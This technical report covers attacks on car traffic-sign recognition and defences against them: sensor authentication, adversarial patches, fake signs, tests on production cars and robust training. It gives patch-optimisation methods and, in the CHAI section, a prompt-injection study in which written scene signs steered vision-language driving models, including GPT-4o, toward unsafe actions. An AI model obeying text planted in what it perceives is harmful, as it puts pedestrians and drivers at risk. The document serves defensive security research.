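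Software can also look for the marks that an attack leaves. Sato and colleagues' detector recognised 96% of infrared laser attacks, but it also raised a false alarm in 6.7% of harmless cases. A car that rejected a sign after every alarm would miss many genuine speed limits, so it would be better for an alarm to make the car require more frames before accepting a reading. For laser interference in general, Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) describes a detector that was more than 90% accurate and ran in real time on a compact computer.

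Domeke and colleagues built a program to counter pulsed light. It compares the brightness of each exposure with its normal value and discards any that deviates too far. In 756 simulated night cases, it found the disturbed exposure every time and rejected no clean ones. The typical brightness error fell from about 60% to 13%. However, the tests disturbed only the long exposure, and never more than one exposure at a time. The prototype also took 109 milliseconds per picture, while a camera that takes 30 frames a second has only 33 milliseconds for each. The camera's manufacturer would have to build in such a check, because commercial cameras normally output only the picture merged from the exposures.

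Domeke and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, shifting the exposure times slightly at random so that a lamp cannot keep hitting the same exposure. Random shifts might also help against stripes, since that attack depends on matching the camera's timing. However, other functions in the car may need frames at regular intervals. Some newer sensors avoid the timing problem by capturing bright and dark areas in a single exposure.

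The car can detect a displaced view by checking whether the horizon and lane markings appear where they should, given its calibration. Many cameras recalibrate themselves while driving, so software that accepts any new angle may adapt to a film that shifts the view. The carmaker should therefore limit how far the calibration can move without a workshop visit. A 20° jump overnight is far too large for normal wear and should switch sign recognition off.

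Comparing images from different cameras helps only if an attack affects the cameras differently. Two cameras behind the same film will record the same wrong view, and two without infrared filters will both record the laser spot. Mobileye's design adds a second camera with a different exposure, mainly to handle blur and flicker. The different exposure could also reveal pulsed light, while an identical spare camera would mostly protect against camera failure.

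### How a camera proves its identity

Optical defences are of little use if someone swaps the camera or inserts a device into its cable. The control unit needs to check which camera it is connected to and whether the picture was changed in transit.

The MIPI Alliance, an industry group, maintains CSI-2, a widely used standard for sending camera data. In 2024 it released a security framework for it, which Hawkes and Wietfeldt (2024), in *Camera Security Framework Addresses Regulatory Requirements*, describe. The framework uses a general protocol for identifying components and setting up protected connections. In simplified form, a typical exchange works like this:

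1. The camera sends a certificate with its public key. The control unit checks that a manufacturer it trusts issued the certificate.
2. The control unit sends a random number, and the camera signs it with a private key that never leaves the camera. An attacker cannot reuse an old answer because the number is new each time.
3. The camera and the control unit agree on temporary secret keys.
4. The camera uses these keys to calculate a message authentication code for the image data and sends it along. The control unit repeats the calculation and rejects the data if the codes differ.

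The code should also cover a frame number. Otherwise a device in the cable could record an empty country road and play it back a few minutes later, as the car enters a village. Recordings from an earlier trip would fail anyway, because the temporary keys have changed.

A genuine certificate shows that a trusted manufacturer made the camera, but it could still have come from a scrapped car and have a scratched lens or old software. The control unit should therefore store the identity of the specific camera fitted to the car. After a camera is replaced, an authorised workshop can register the new one through the protected diagnostic access and then calibrate it.

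The four specifications in the MIPI framework cover the protection of image data, the management of identities and keys, common security profiles, and the protection of the control interface. The last was still in development in November 2024. The control interface carries settings such as the exposure time. An attacker who could change them might make every picture too dark to read, and the image data would still pass its check.

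The protection runs from the image sensor to the control unit, through any bridge chips between them. Legitimate changes to the picture along the way also make the code invalid. If a separate processor corrects the colours, it has to check the incoming data and calculate a new code after the correction, and the carmaker has to protect that processor as carefully as the control unit.

Encryption is optional in the framework. It protects privacy by keeping other people from viewing the pictures, but the car does not need it to detect changes to them.

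The control unit should discard any frame that fails a check. A single failure needs no further response, because it may come from electrical noise and the tracking software can work without one frame. After a longer run of failures, the car should clear the displayed speed limit and turn on the warning light. Authentication lets the control unit reject false pictures, but it cannot guarantee that a real one arrives, because an attacker can always cut the cable.

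### Protecting only part of the picture

Calculating codes takes computing power and produces heat, which is a problem in a small camera behind a sunlit windscreen. A camera with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 12 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second produces about 93 megabytes of data per second. The MIPI framework therefore lets designers choose how much of each frame to protect, based on how critical the data is.

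If the camera protects only every tenth row, the data to check falls to about 9 megabytes per second, and the check would still detect a replacement of the whole picture. But a sign 50 metres away covers 40 rows, and only four of them would be protected. An attacker with a device in the cable could alter the other 36, which might well be enough to turn a 30 into an 80. At 200 metres, only one protected row would cross the sign.

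Partial protection of this kind is good at detecting a swapped camera or a recorded video, but it often misses a small change in the right place. Protecting complete frames makes more sense for sign recognition. If the hardware allows it, the camera could protect every third frame in full, and the sign recognition could use only those frames. This would reduce the load to about 31 megabytes per second. A system that needs 15 frames to accept a speed limit would then take 1.5 seconds instead of half a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres in 1.5 seconds.

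### Protecting the speed limit on the vehicle network

Once the control unit has recognised the 30 sign, it sends the limit to the speed assistance, often over a controller area network (CAN), the most common type of vehicle network. CAN has no built-in way to check who sent a message. Any device on the same network can send "80" in the format the speed assistance expects.

The usual remedy is another message authentication code. The two control units share a secret key, and the sender calculates the code from the speed limit and a counter that goes up with every message. The receiver accepts the message only if the code is correct and the counter is higher than the last one it accepted. The counter prevents an attacker from recording a genuine "80" message on a country road and replaying it in a village, because the old message's number has already been used.

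A classic CAN message holds only 8 bytes. A common arrangement uses 3 bytes for a shortened code and 1 byte for the last digits of the counter, which leaves 4 bytes for the speed limit and other data. The receiver works out the rest of the counter from the last message it accepted. A 3-byte code has about 16.8 million possible values. An attacker who guessed ten times a second would need 19 days on average to find a correct one, and the receiver should raise an alarm long before that. Newer versions of CAN carry longer messages, so they have room for longer codes.

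A counter does not stop an attacker from holding a message back. If a device blocks the new "30" message, the speed assistance may keep using the old limit of 50. The sender should therefore repeat the limit at short intervals, for example every tenth of a second, and the receiver should discard the limit if several messages in a row fail to arrive. The counter must also keep its value when the battery is changed. If it restarted at zero with the same key, old recorded messages would become valid again.

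Monitoring software can look for suspicious messages without cryptographic keys, but replayed messages are hard to recognise because they were once genuine. Won, Ahmed and Lin report in the USENIX programme that their detector raised the score for replay attacks from 0.60 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms. A message counter rejects every simple replay, so a monitor is more useful as an addition to the counter, or in older cars that cannot check authentication codes.

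These measures matter most against someone who plugs a device into the car. André Weimerskirch of the security company Block Harbor says in the same programme that confirmed security incidents in cars are still mostly theft and chip tuning (altering the engine's software). An owner who wants to silence the speed warning would fit this pattern. With authenticated messages, a cheap adapter in the diagnostic socket would no longer be enough, because the owner would also need the secret key.

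A valid code made with a shared key shows only that the sender is one of the units that hold the key. If the entertainment system had the same key, an intruder there could forge the speed limit, so the carmaker should give the key only to the units that send or check the limit. Even then, an intruder who controls the sign recognition unit can make it produce valid codes for false limits.

Ali and Malik tried to identify devices by tiny differences in their electrical signals caused by variations in manufacturing. Their system recognised eight devices with 99.5% accuracy under controlled mounting conditions and 93.6% without them. They used development boards, not control units in a car. The method might reveal a counterfeit part that uses a copied key, but it would not detect false software on the original unit.

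### Genuine pictures of a false scene

Authentication proves that a picture came from the right camera and did not change on the way, but it does not detect tampering that happens before the camera records the picture. If an infrared laser puts a spot on a 30 speed limit sign, the camera records the spot, calculates a correct authentication code and sends the picture to the control unit, which accepts it. Authentication also misses film over the lens, pulsed light and a sticker on the sign.

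The camera itself can also be compromised. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) treats sensors as part of the equipment a car has to trust, and examines malicious code that secretly alters their output. If such code changes the picture before the camera calculates the authentication code, the control unit will not detect the change. Secure boot inside the camera makes it harder to install malicious code later, but does not help if a supplier delivered the camera with that code already signed.

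## Altered and fake signs and their effect on real cars

Anyone who can reach the village's 30 km/h sign can change what the camera records without touching the car. A common method is to attach an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to make a neural network misread an image. Patches often fool research models. Attempts to hide signs from cars on the market have mostly failed, partly because of how the cars process the network's readings, but fake signs have worked much better.

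### Hiding, appearing and misreading

In a hiding attack on the village's 30 sign, a patch leaves the car displaying the 50 from the previous road.

An appearing attack can use a poster that the network detects as an 80 speed limit sign. The poster can hang on a garden wall or the back of a van, so the attacker doesn't have to touch a real sign. The simplest poster is a good copy of a real sign, which would fool many drivers too. Most research is on pictures that a network detects as signs but people don't recognise as signs.

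Researchers have less often tested real cars with patches that make one limit look like another.

### How an attacker optimises a patch

A program pastes an arbitrary pattern onto a picture of the sign and runs the result through a neural network. It then changes the pattern slightly to lower the network's score for the true sign, and repeats this many times. For an appearing attack, it instead raises the score for the sign the attacker wants the network to detect.

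A pattern made for a single picture usually fails outdoors. The sign looks five times as wide at 10 metres as at 50, and the angle and light change as the car approaches. The program therefore tries each version of the pattern on many altered copies of the picture. It looks for the pattern p that makes this average as small as possible:

Average of s(T(x, p)) over many random choices of T

Here x is the picture of the sign, T is a random change of size, angle or brightness, and s is the network's score for the true sign. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation.

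The pattern also has to work once printed. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, kept their colour values within the middle three quarters of the range, because printers reproduce extreme values poorly. Another design puts a small pattern in the centre of a poster for short distances and a larger one around it for long distances.

A patch optimised on a substitute model often fails against other models. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested an older fake stop sign in simulated scenes. The sign fooled the model it was made for 98.6% of the time, but fooled seven other models only 0.5% to 20.4% of the time.

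### Patches that people overlook

A patch over the digits works well but is easy to notice, and a road crew may remove it. Ji and colleagues put the pattern in a thin ring along the edge of the sign instead, leaving the digits visible. On digital images, the ring's highest success rate in fooling each of four research models ranged from 80% to 92%.

The researchers then printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. The attack succeeded in 78.3% of cases against the model it was designed for, and in 43% to 52% against the other three. Even at 1.5 metres, a 20 cm print looks as large as a 60 cm sign at 4.5 metres, and a car should have read the sign long before getting that close. The researchers also cropped the photographs to the sign, so the models didn't have to find it in a street scene.

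In *Artistic Adversarial Examples*, Zhuge, Tsuruoka and colleagues made patches that look like ordinary graffiti. The patches succeeded up to 72.8% of the time against research models. A road crew that saw such a patch might well leave it until the next routine cleaning.

Other attacks are visible only at certain moments. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes patches of fluorescent ink, like the backdoor trigger described earlier, but this attack does not require tampering with the model. An attacker can also project a pattern of light onto the sign, which *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes as easy to carry out and hard to notice.

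Projecting a pattern onto a sign leaves no trace once the projector is off, but the attacker has to bring bulky equipment close to the sign. Daylight can also wash out the pattern. These limits matter less to an attacker who projects a complete fake sign onto a dark wall, since the image may need to appear only briefly.

### Reflective patches at night

In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) used the car's own headlights instead of a projector. They made patches from retroreflective sheeting, the material that makes ordinary road signs bright at night by sending light back towards its source. A white patch on a white part of the sign is hard to see by day, but at night the headlights make it much brighter than its surroundings. The camera sits close enough to the headlights to record the reflection.

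How often a patch fools a model depends on its position. In simulations, randomly placed patches succeeded in at most 24% of cases, while optimised ones often reached 100%. Even optimised patches on stop signs fooled one detector in at most 5% of cases.

In outdoor tests with a research model, the reflective patch on a US 65 mph sign covered about 6% of the sign and worked more than 90% of the time in light of up to 4,000 lux, which is typical of early evening. The patch on a stop sign needed darker conditions, from about 20 minutes before sunset. Fifty people rated how unnatural the signs looked on a scale from 1 to 5. Unaltered signs scored 1.81 and signs with reflective patches 2.04, while earlier kinds of patches scored at least 3.69.

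### Fake signs made with an image generator

Ma and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art but that a detector identifies as a sign. The generator first draws a picture from a description. A program then adjusts the picture until the detector identifies it as the chosen sign, while keeping out features that people would recognise, such as the word "STOP".

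People and networks rely on different features. When the researchers removed the word from generated stop signs, only 19% of people still recognised a stop sign, but the detector detected one 82% of the time. Removing the usual shape or colour reduced its detection rate to between 60% and 70%.

The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 cm wide and filmed them from up to 30 metres away in sun, under cloud and at night. On average, the detector reported the chosen sign in 83.3% of frames. Fake 5 km/h signs worked in more than 96% of frames even at night, while the rate for fake stop signs fell to 47.8%.

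The pictures were not perfectly disguised. In a survey of 121 people, 21% saw a real sign in them, and only 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life.

### Four commercial cars on a parking deck

Until recently, researchers had tested few of these attacks on production cars, and usually on just one model. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025, tested hiding attacks on four models. The paper doesn't specify which four, but lists five candidates: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

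The researchers chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that had already fooled models other than the ones they were made for. None of the code was public, so they rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original authors. They optimised each attack on two substitute models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed patches for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign.

The researchers drove each car towards the sign at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the empty roof of a parking garage, starting about 50 metres away. They tested on sunny afternoons and repeated every combination three times. An attack counted as successful if the car did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which for a stop sign is before the car reaches it. The cars displayed a new speed limit only as they passed the sign.

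Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gives five pairs of car and sign. Each pair faced three attacks built on two substitute models, for a total of 30 combinations:

| Car | Sign | Combinations tested | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | Stop | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 25 mph | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 mph | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 mph | 6 | 0 |

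All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. RP2 built on Faster R-CNN and SIB built on YOLOv5 both hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three runs. Every other combination failed in all three, so the overall success rate was 2 out of 30, or 6.67%.

The original papers reported success rates against unfamiliar models of 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE, an average of 51.6%. FTE had also fooled one unidentified production car in its original paper, but it failed against all four cars in the new study. The 51.6% average is not quite comparable with the new study's average, because the original papers mostly measured success per frame and the new study measured it per approach to a sign.

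The results for car 2 show that a production system can be more vulnerable than research models. In its original paper, RP2 fooled unfamiliar models less than a fifth of the time, but one version of it fooled this car in every run. The researchers could not explain why because they had no access to the car's software.

### A sign remembered for 60 seconds

The researchers suspected that the cars store a sign after detecting it. To test this, they parked each car, held up an ordinary sign at the roadside for one or three seconds and then hid it. After waiting 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had been.

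Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved as if the sign were still there, displaying the new speed limit when they passed the empty spot. Car 2 also kept showing the stop sign until it had passed the spot. This happened in every run, even after 60 seconds. Car 1 never retained the sign.

After losing sight of the sign, the three cars kept it in a spatial memory until they had passed its position. Ordinary tracking software usually keeps a lost object for less than 3 seconds.

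Spatial memory makes hiding attacks harder. If the patch on the village's 30 sign fails long enough for the car to store the sign, the car will display 30 even if the patch works for the rest of the approach. The same memory makes appearing attacks easier, because the fake sign has to work only once. One second was enough in the parked cars, so the car might also store a projected sign that disappears after a second.

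However, memory cannot explain all the failed attacks. Car 1 had no memory and still recognised the stop sign in all 18 attack runs. The attacks fooled only car 2, which did remember stop signs. The patches probably also failed because the cars' networks differed from the substitute models.

### Calculating the effect of memory

Researchers usually report the average share of frames in which an attack works, but this average can be badly misleading when a car has spatial memory. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* gives the example of an attack that never works in one half of the approach and always works in the other, for an average of 50%. A hiding attack with this pattern always fails because the car stores the sign in the half where the attack doesn't work, while an appearing attack always succeeds because the car stores the fake sign in the other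 half.

The paper proposes two formulas for the success rate over a whole approach, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

SysHA = f₁^(d/(nvt)) × f₂^(d/(nvt)) × … × fₙ^(d/(nvt))

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(d/(nvt)) × (1 − f₂)^(d/(nvt)) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(d/(nvt))

The symbols have these meanings:

- d is the distance from which the system can normally detect the sign.
- n is the number of equal stretches into which the researchers divide that distance.
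- fᵢ is the share of frames in stretch i in which the attack works.
- v is the car's speed.
- t is the shortest time the car needs to see a sign before storing it.

In time t, the car travels vt metres. The paper calls each stretch of this length a memory segment, and the approach contains d/(vt) of them. Dividing that number by n gives the exponent, the number of memory segments in each measured stretch. A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment, so the formula multiplies the success rates. An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment, so the second formula multiplies the failure rates and subtracts the result from 1.

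For example, suppose a car passes through five memory segments and an attack works in 50% of the frames in each. A hiding attack succeeds with a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and an appearing attack with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. With two segments, the figures would be 25% and 75%.

The researchers applied the first formula to RP2, using a research model that the attacker knows completely. They measured how often the patch hid a stop sign at different distances:

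| Distance from the sign | Frames in which the patch hid it |
|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% |

The attack's average is 56.8%, but between 5 and 10 metres, the model detected the sign in nine out of ten frames. At 30 mph (48 km/h), a car that needs one second to store a sign has an exponent of about 0.37, and the formula gives a success rate of 15%. If half a second is enough, the rate falls to about 2%. The researchers' average success rate across three speeds from 25 to 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second was 6.6%.

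The same calculation reduced FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%, while SIB kept more of its effect, falling from 87.1% to 45.1%. Against six models unknown to the attacker, the average for the three hiding attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. SIB also includes an appearing attack, which reached 64.2% against unknown models, compared with 12.4% for its hiding attack.

Under the formulas, fooling a larger share of frames can also matter little to an attacker. The poster with separate patterns for short and long distances raised the average share of fooled frames from below 70% to above 80%, but it raised the success rate over a car's whole approach only from 98.2% to 100%. A simpler poster would have done almost as well.

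The calculation has two weaknesses. It treats the memory segments as independent, although a patch that fools the network in one segment is more likely to fool it in the next. It therefore probably understates how often hiding attacks succeed. It also counts a sign as detected even if the car sees it only at the last moment. That is early enough for a speed limit that appears when the car passes the sign. But a car at 30 mph needs about 11 metres to stop even under hard braking, so it would run past a stop sign it first detected at 7 metres.

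### Limits of the NDSS study

The slow speed probably made hiding the sign harder than it would be in traffic. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but only 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h. If the car needs one second to store a sign and the patch works 90% of the time in each memory segment, the formula gives a success rate for the patch of about 10% at 5 mph and 68% at 50 km/h. Motion blur could also change the result at higher speeds. The low success rate on the parking deck is therefore weak evidence of how well the patch would work on a village road.

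All the runs took place in bright daylight, and there were only three per combination, which limits what the results can establish. The cars were from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Because they are anonymous, outsiders cannot repeat the test on the same models or check whether the maker of car 2 has fixed the weakness since the researchers reported it.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The real share could be much smaller, because the estimate includes all sales of the five candidate brands, even the one they did not test, and depends on a brand's other models behaving like the one tested.

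The temporary signs were not on any map, so the cars could rely only on their cameras. If a patch hides the sign in the village, a European car that combines its camera with an up-to-date map might still show the speed limit of 30.

The study did not test misreadings either. If a patch makes the 30 sign look like an 80 for part of the approach, the result depends on which reading the car keeps. A car that keeps its first reading is most vulnerable to a patch that works from far away. If later readings replace earlier ones, the patch has to work when the car is close to the sign.

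### Later tests on production cars

Tsuruoka and colleagues tested their reflective patches on a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan Note, using a Japanese 30 km/h sign. They drove each car towards the sign from 50 metres away at 5 km/h, 20 times with the patch and 20 times without it. The patch reduced the recognition rate from 95% to 40% in the Toyota and from 90% to 25% in the Nissan. In the examples they published, the Toyota kept displaying the previous limit of 50 km/h, and the Nissan displayed 60 km/h.

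This is the strongest published evidence that a patch can affect speed limit recognition in cars on sale. The attack worked even though each approach lasted 36 seconds and gave the car many chances to store the sign. The researchers think it succeeded because the headlights activate the patch throughout the approach. They tested only two cars and one type of sign, and the patch does nothing in bright daylight.

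Ma and colleagues tested their generated pictures on two production cars from unnamed major brands. They drove past posters of the pictures on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each arrangement, and watched the car's display. Between runs, they moved the car away to clear its memory. The fake signs appeared on the display in 97% of the runs. One car reported a 5 km/h limit. The researchers also used a fake warning sign for children crossing.

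This fits the prediction that spatial memory helps appearing attacks, although the pictures had also done well in single frames.

The risk assessment described earlier gave a patch on the sign a high feasibility rating based only on the effort it takes. A carmaker could use the NDSS results to argue for a lower rating for ordinary stickers that hide speed limits in daylight, provided its own cars pass a similar test at normal speeds. The later tests do not justify a lower rating for reflective patches or fake signs.

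### From a wrong reading to a wrong manoeuvre

All these tests on production cars checked what the car displayed. In a car that also acts on signs, a wrong reading still has to pass through the planning and control software before it can affect how the car drives.

*Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes patches on pedestrians' T-shirts that make the network falsely detect a stop sign when the pedestrians stand close together. In several tests, the network detected the sign often but the car did not stop. The researchers have not yet explained why. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier study in which attacks that hid objects more than 70% of the time had no effect on a complete driving system.

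Whether a fake sign affects a car may depend partly on the distance at which the sign starts to work. In a driving simulator, Ma and colleagues' fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three older fake signs never did. The new sign fooled the car's sign recognition from 30 metres away. One of the older signs did so only from about 15 metres, which left the car too little time to react.

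### Written instructions for a driving model

Some experimental vehicles use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Such a model can read any words in the scene and may treat them as instructions. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could exploit this with a readable sign.

One target was DriveLM, a research system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about pictures from six cameras and then chooses an action. In a typical scene, people are crossing the road and the car should brake. The researchers digitally added a sign to the pictures, with words such as "Proceed" or "Turn left". A program searched for the wording and colours that most often produced the attacker's chosen action. The same word could fail in one colour combination and succeed in another.

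With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the system chose the attacker's action in 81.8% of the tests, compared with 6.2% without a sign. The signs worked equally well on pictures the program had not used in its search. With InternVL, a smaller model with public weights, the rate was 54.7%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked.

The researchers tested printed signs only on a small robot car indoors. A second robot blocked its way, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o's command was to go ahead in 87.8% of tests with the sign on the second robot, 92.5% with the sign nearby, and 4.3% without a sign. In one answer, the model mentioned the risk of a collision but still followed the sign.

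These results do not show that cars on sale have the same weakness. The 81.8% comes from edited pictures and a research system, not a production car. The researchers also assumed that the attacker knows the developer's instructions to the model. A conventional sign classifier can only choose from a fixed list of signs, so it may mistake a poster with the word "Proceed" for a speed limit sign, but it cannot follow the written command.

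A carmaker that adds a vision-language model to its driving software would need to test it with written signs as well as patches, because a plain sign with a few words could pass every check that looks for unusual patterns.

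## Making sign recognition harder to deceive

Reflective patches and fake signs have fooled production cars, so carmakers have reason to doubt some camera readings. Engineers can train the neural network so that patches fool it less often, and they can check each reading against other evidence before the car acts on it. They also have to decide what the car does if the camera reads a speed limit of 80 in a village where the map lists 30.

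### Training on altered pictures

In adversarial training, a program attacks the network while the network is still learning. For each training picture, it searches for the small change that increases the network's error most, then adjusts the network to give the correct answer anyway. It looks for the parameters w that make this average as small as possible:

Average of max L(w, x + d, y) over all training pictures

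Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, d is a change to the pixels and L is the training error. "Max" means the program uses the most harmful d within a fixed limit, such as 8 steps on the 0 to 255 colour scale.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. One explanation, summarised in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), is that ordinary networks rely partly on patterns that predict the label well but that tiny changes can destroy. If a faint texture helps to distinguish speed limit signs for 30 from those for 80, adversarial training teaches the network to ignore it, which leaves less information for telling the two apart.

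Research papers rarely state how large this loss is. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated it for 184 adversarially trained models by comparing each with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the picture collection and the kind of change. With the same limit on the changes, the average loss was 7.6 points for a collection with ten kinds of object and 17.5 for one with a hundred. The most robust model for the ten-object collection correctly classified 93.6% of clean pictures and 75.3% of attacked ones.

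None of these collections tests whether a network can tell kinds of road signs apart. People design signs to be easy to distinguish, so the loss may be smaller for signs. A carmaker would have to measure the loss against its own ordinary model.

Adversarial training protects best against the kind of change used in training, and even that protection can be incomplete. In *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification*, Etim (2024) added carefully placed shadows to pictures of five American signs. A network trained on shadowed signs still misread three of the five. Etim also cites earlier work in which training against small changes across the whole picture gave limited protection from physical attacks, while training on pictures with adversarial rectangles pasted in helped considerably.

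*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes attacks that imitate the natural wear on old signs, and a version of adversarial training that adds such damage to half of the training pictures. This training could be worthwhile even for a carmaker that doesn't expect attacks, because its cars will encounter many worn signs.

### Learning from descriptions of signs

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) describes a method called LAMDA, which uses written descriptions instead of attacked pictures to teach a network which features of a sign matter.

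Before training, a vision-language model describes the shape, colours and symbols of each kind of sign. Another model turns these descriptions, and short names such as "speed limit 50", into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Training then minimises three errors at once:

L = L(class) + λ L(description) + μ L(name)

The first term is the usual classification error. The second grows when the network's internal features for a picture do not match the description of the correct sign. The third grows when the network's scores do not reflect how closely the names of the signs are related. The weights λ and μ worked best at 1. Engineers discard the text parts after training, so the network in the car runs as fast as before.

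The researchers trained four network designs on the 43 kinds of German sign and on 16 kinds of American sign from the LISA collection. They tested shadows, patches of natural light and RP2, the printed patch that also appeared in the tests on production cars. These are the results for ResNet-18 on German signs:

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | LAMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.0% | 99.99% |
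| Natural light | 75.8% | 79.4% |
| Shadow | 61.4% | 73.9% |
| RP2 patch | 50.4% | 54.8% |

LAMDA improved accuracy under attack for every combination of network, attack and sign collection, while each of the nine other defences lowered it for at least one. Three of the nine changed the training, using softer labels, added blur or noise, or randomly switching off parts of the network. The other six altered the test picture, for example by compressing it, smoothing it or averaging the answers for several noisy copies. A simple defence did better than LAMDA in individual cases. For example, JPEG compression raised ResNet-18's accuracy under the RP2 patch by 8.7 points, twice as much as LAMDA did. The comparison left out adversarial training because all methods had to learn from clean pictures only.

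The content of the descriptions seems to matter. Accuracy under the shadow attack was 12.5 points higher with the descriptions than with ordinary training, but 6.4 points lower than with ordinary training when the researchers replaced them with irrelevant text.

In a small physical test, two printed bars covered about 19% of the surface of a real 35 mph sign, which was photographed from four distances. The four ordinary networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the LAMDA versions did so in 12. The longest distance was 4.58 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second, so the test provides little evidence of how the networks perform at the distances at which a car should read the sign.

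There are other reasons for caution. In the table, LAMDA still misread 45% of the German signs with an RP2 patch. The attacks targeted two fixed models rather than the networks under test, and MohajerAnsari and colleagues leave testing against attackers with direct access to the network for future work. They also report that all four LAMDA networks reached 99.99% accuracy on clean German signs. That is about one error in 10,000 pictures for four quite different designs, and it would be good for another team to repeat the result.

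### Cleaning the picture first

Engineers can also repair the image before the network processes it, without changing the network itself. SafeSign, the system in *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition*, reconstructs the parts of a sign that a projector, laser, infrared lamp or shadow has altered. It improved average recognition accuracy by up to 54.8%.

Other programs look for printed patches and blank them out. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 patch defences, mostly on pictures of pedestrians with patches that hide them from detectors. Without a defence, the detectors scored 31 out of 100 on average. A program called NutNet raised the score to 77 and took only 71 milliseconds per picture.

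When Ma and colleagues tested the NutNet filter on traffic signs, 44% of their generated fakes still worked, and the detector found only 4% of the genuine signs. With another filter, NAPGuard, the detector found 97% of genuine signs, but 83% of the fakes got through. The fakes look so much like ordinary signs and street art that a filter tends to remove both fake and genuine signs or keep both. Carmakers should therefore not choose such a filter based on pedestrian tests.

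### Attackers who adapt

A common objection to all these defences is that researchers test them against old attacks, while a real attacker would study the defence and design a patch to get past it. For example, an attacker who knows that a filter detects abrupt changes in colour can optimise the patch to have smoother patterns.

Zheng and colleagues found that this works against many filters. Attackers could easily bypass SAC, the fastest program in the comparison. PAD held up well, partly because its large, complicated model is hard to optimise against, but it took about 32 seconds per picture, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres.

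The objection is weaker against defences that target something the patch needs to work. Two of the programs look for unusually strong reactions inside the network or unusually dense detail in the picture. A patch that avoids these features also loses much of its ability to deceive. But the two programs' average scores were low to begin with, at 57 and 59, so an attacker may not need to adapt at all.

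Keeping the defence secret is as unreliable as keeping the model secret. UNECE requires manufacturers to have a process for assessing whether their security measures still work as new threats appear. A manufacturer that uses a patch filter must therefore attack it again with full knowledge of how it works, and replace it if it fails. Some researchers have looked for a defence that no future patch can defeat, at least within stated limits.

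### Covering the patch without knowing where it is

The best-known defence of this kind is *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021). It covers part of the picture with a blank square, called a mask, runs the network on the masked picture, and repeats this with the mask in other places. If the masks are large enough and overlap enough, at least one of them will hide the whole patch.

The difficulty is knowing which answer to trust. Suppose the picture of the village's 30 sign is 12 columns wide and a sticker can be at most 2 columns wide. Four masks cover columns 1–4, 4–7, 7–10 and 9–12, so any such sticker fits completely under at least one of them. The attacker puts the sticker on columns 11 and 12:

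| Mask | Columns covered | Is the sticker visible? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–4 | Yes | 80 |
| B | 4–7 | Yes | 50 |
| C | 7–10 | Yes | 80 |
| D | 9–12 | No | 30 |

If all four answers were the same, the program would accept that answer and stop. Here the most common answer is 80, but B and D give different answers, so the program tests each of them with a second mask.

The program keeps B in place and adds A, B, C and D in turn. The answers are 50, 50, 50 and 30, because adding D hides the sticker. Since the answers differ, the program rejects 50. It then keeps D in place and again adds each of the four in turn. The sticker stays hidden, so all four answers are 30 and the program accepts 30. If no minority answer had passed this test, the program would have returned the majority answer.

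Engineers can check in advance whether this will work for a given picture. They take the clean picture, apply every possible pair of masks and see whether the network always gives the right answer. If it does, no single patch of the assumed size can change the final result, whatever the attacker prints on it, for these reasons:

- At least one mask hides the patch and gives the right answer, so the first round can never agree on a wrong one.
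- A wrong answer cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks will hide the patch and produce the right answer.
- The right answer always passes the second round, because the first mask has already removed the patch.

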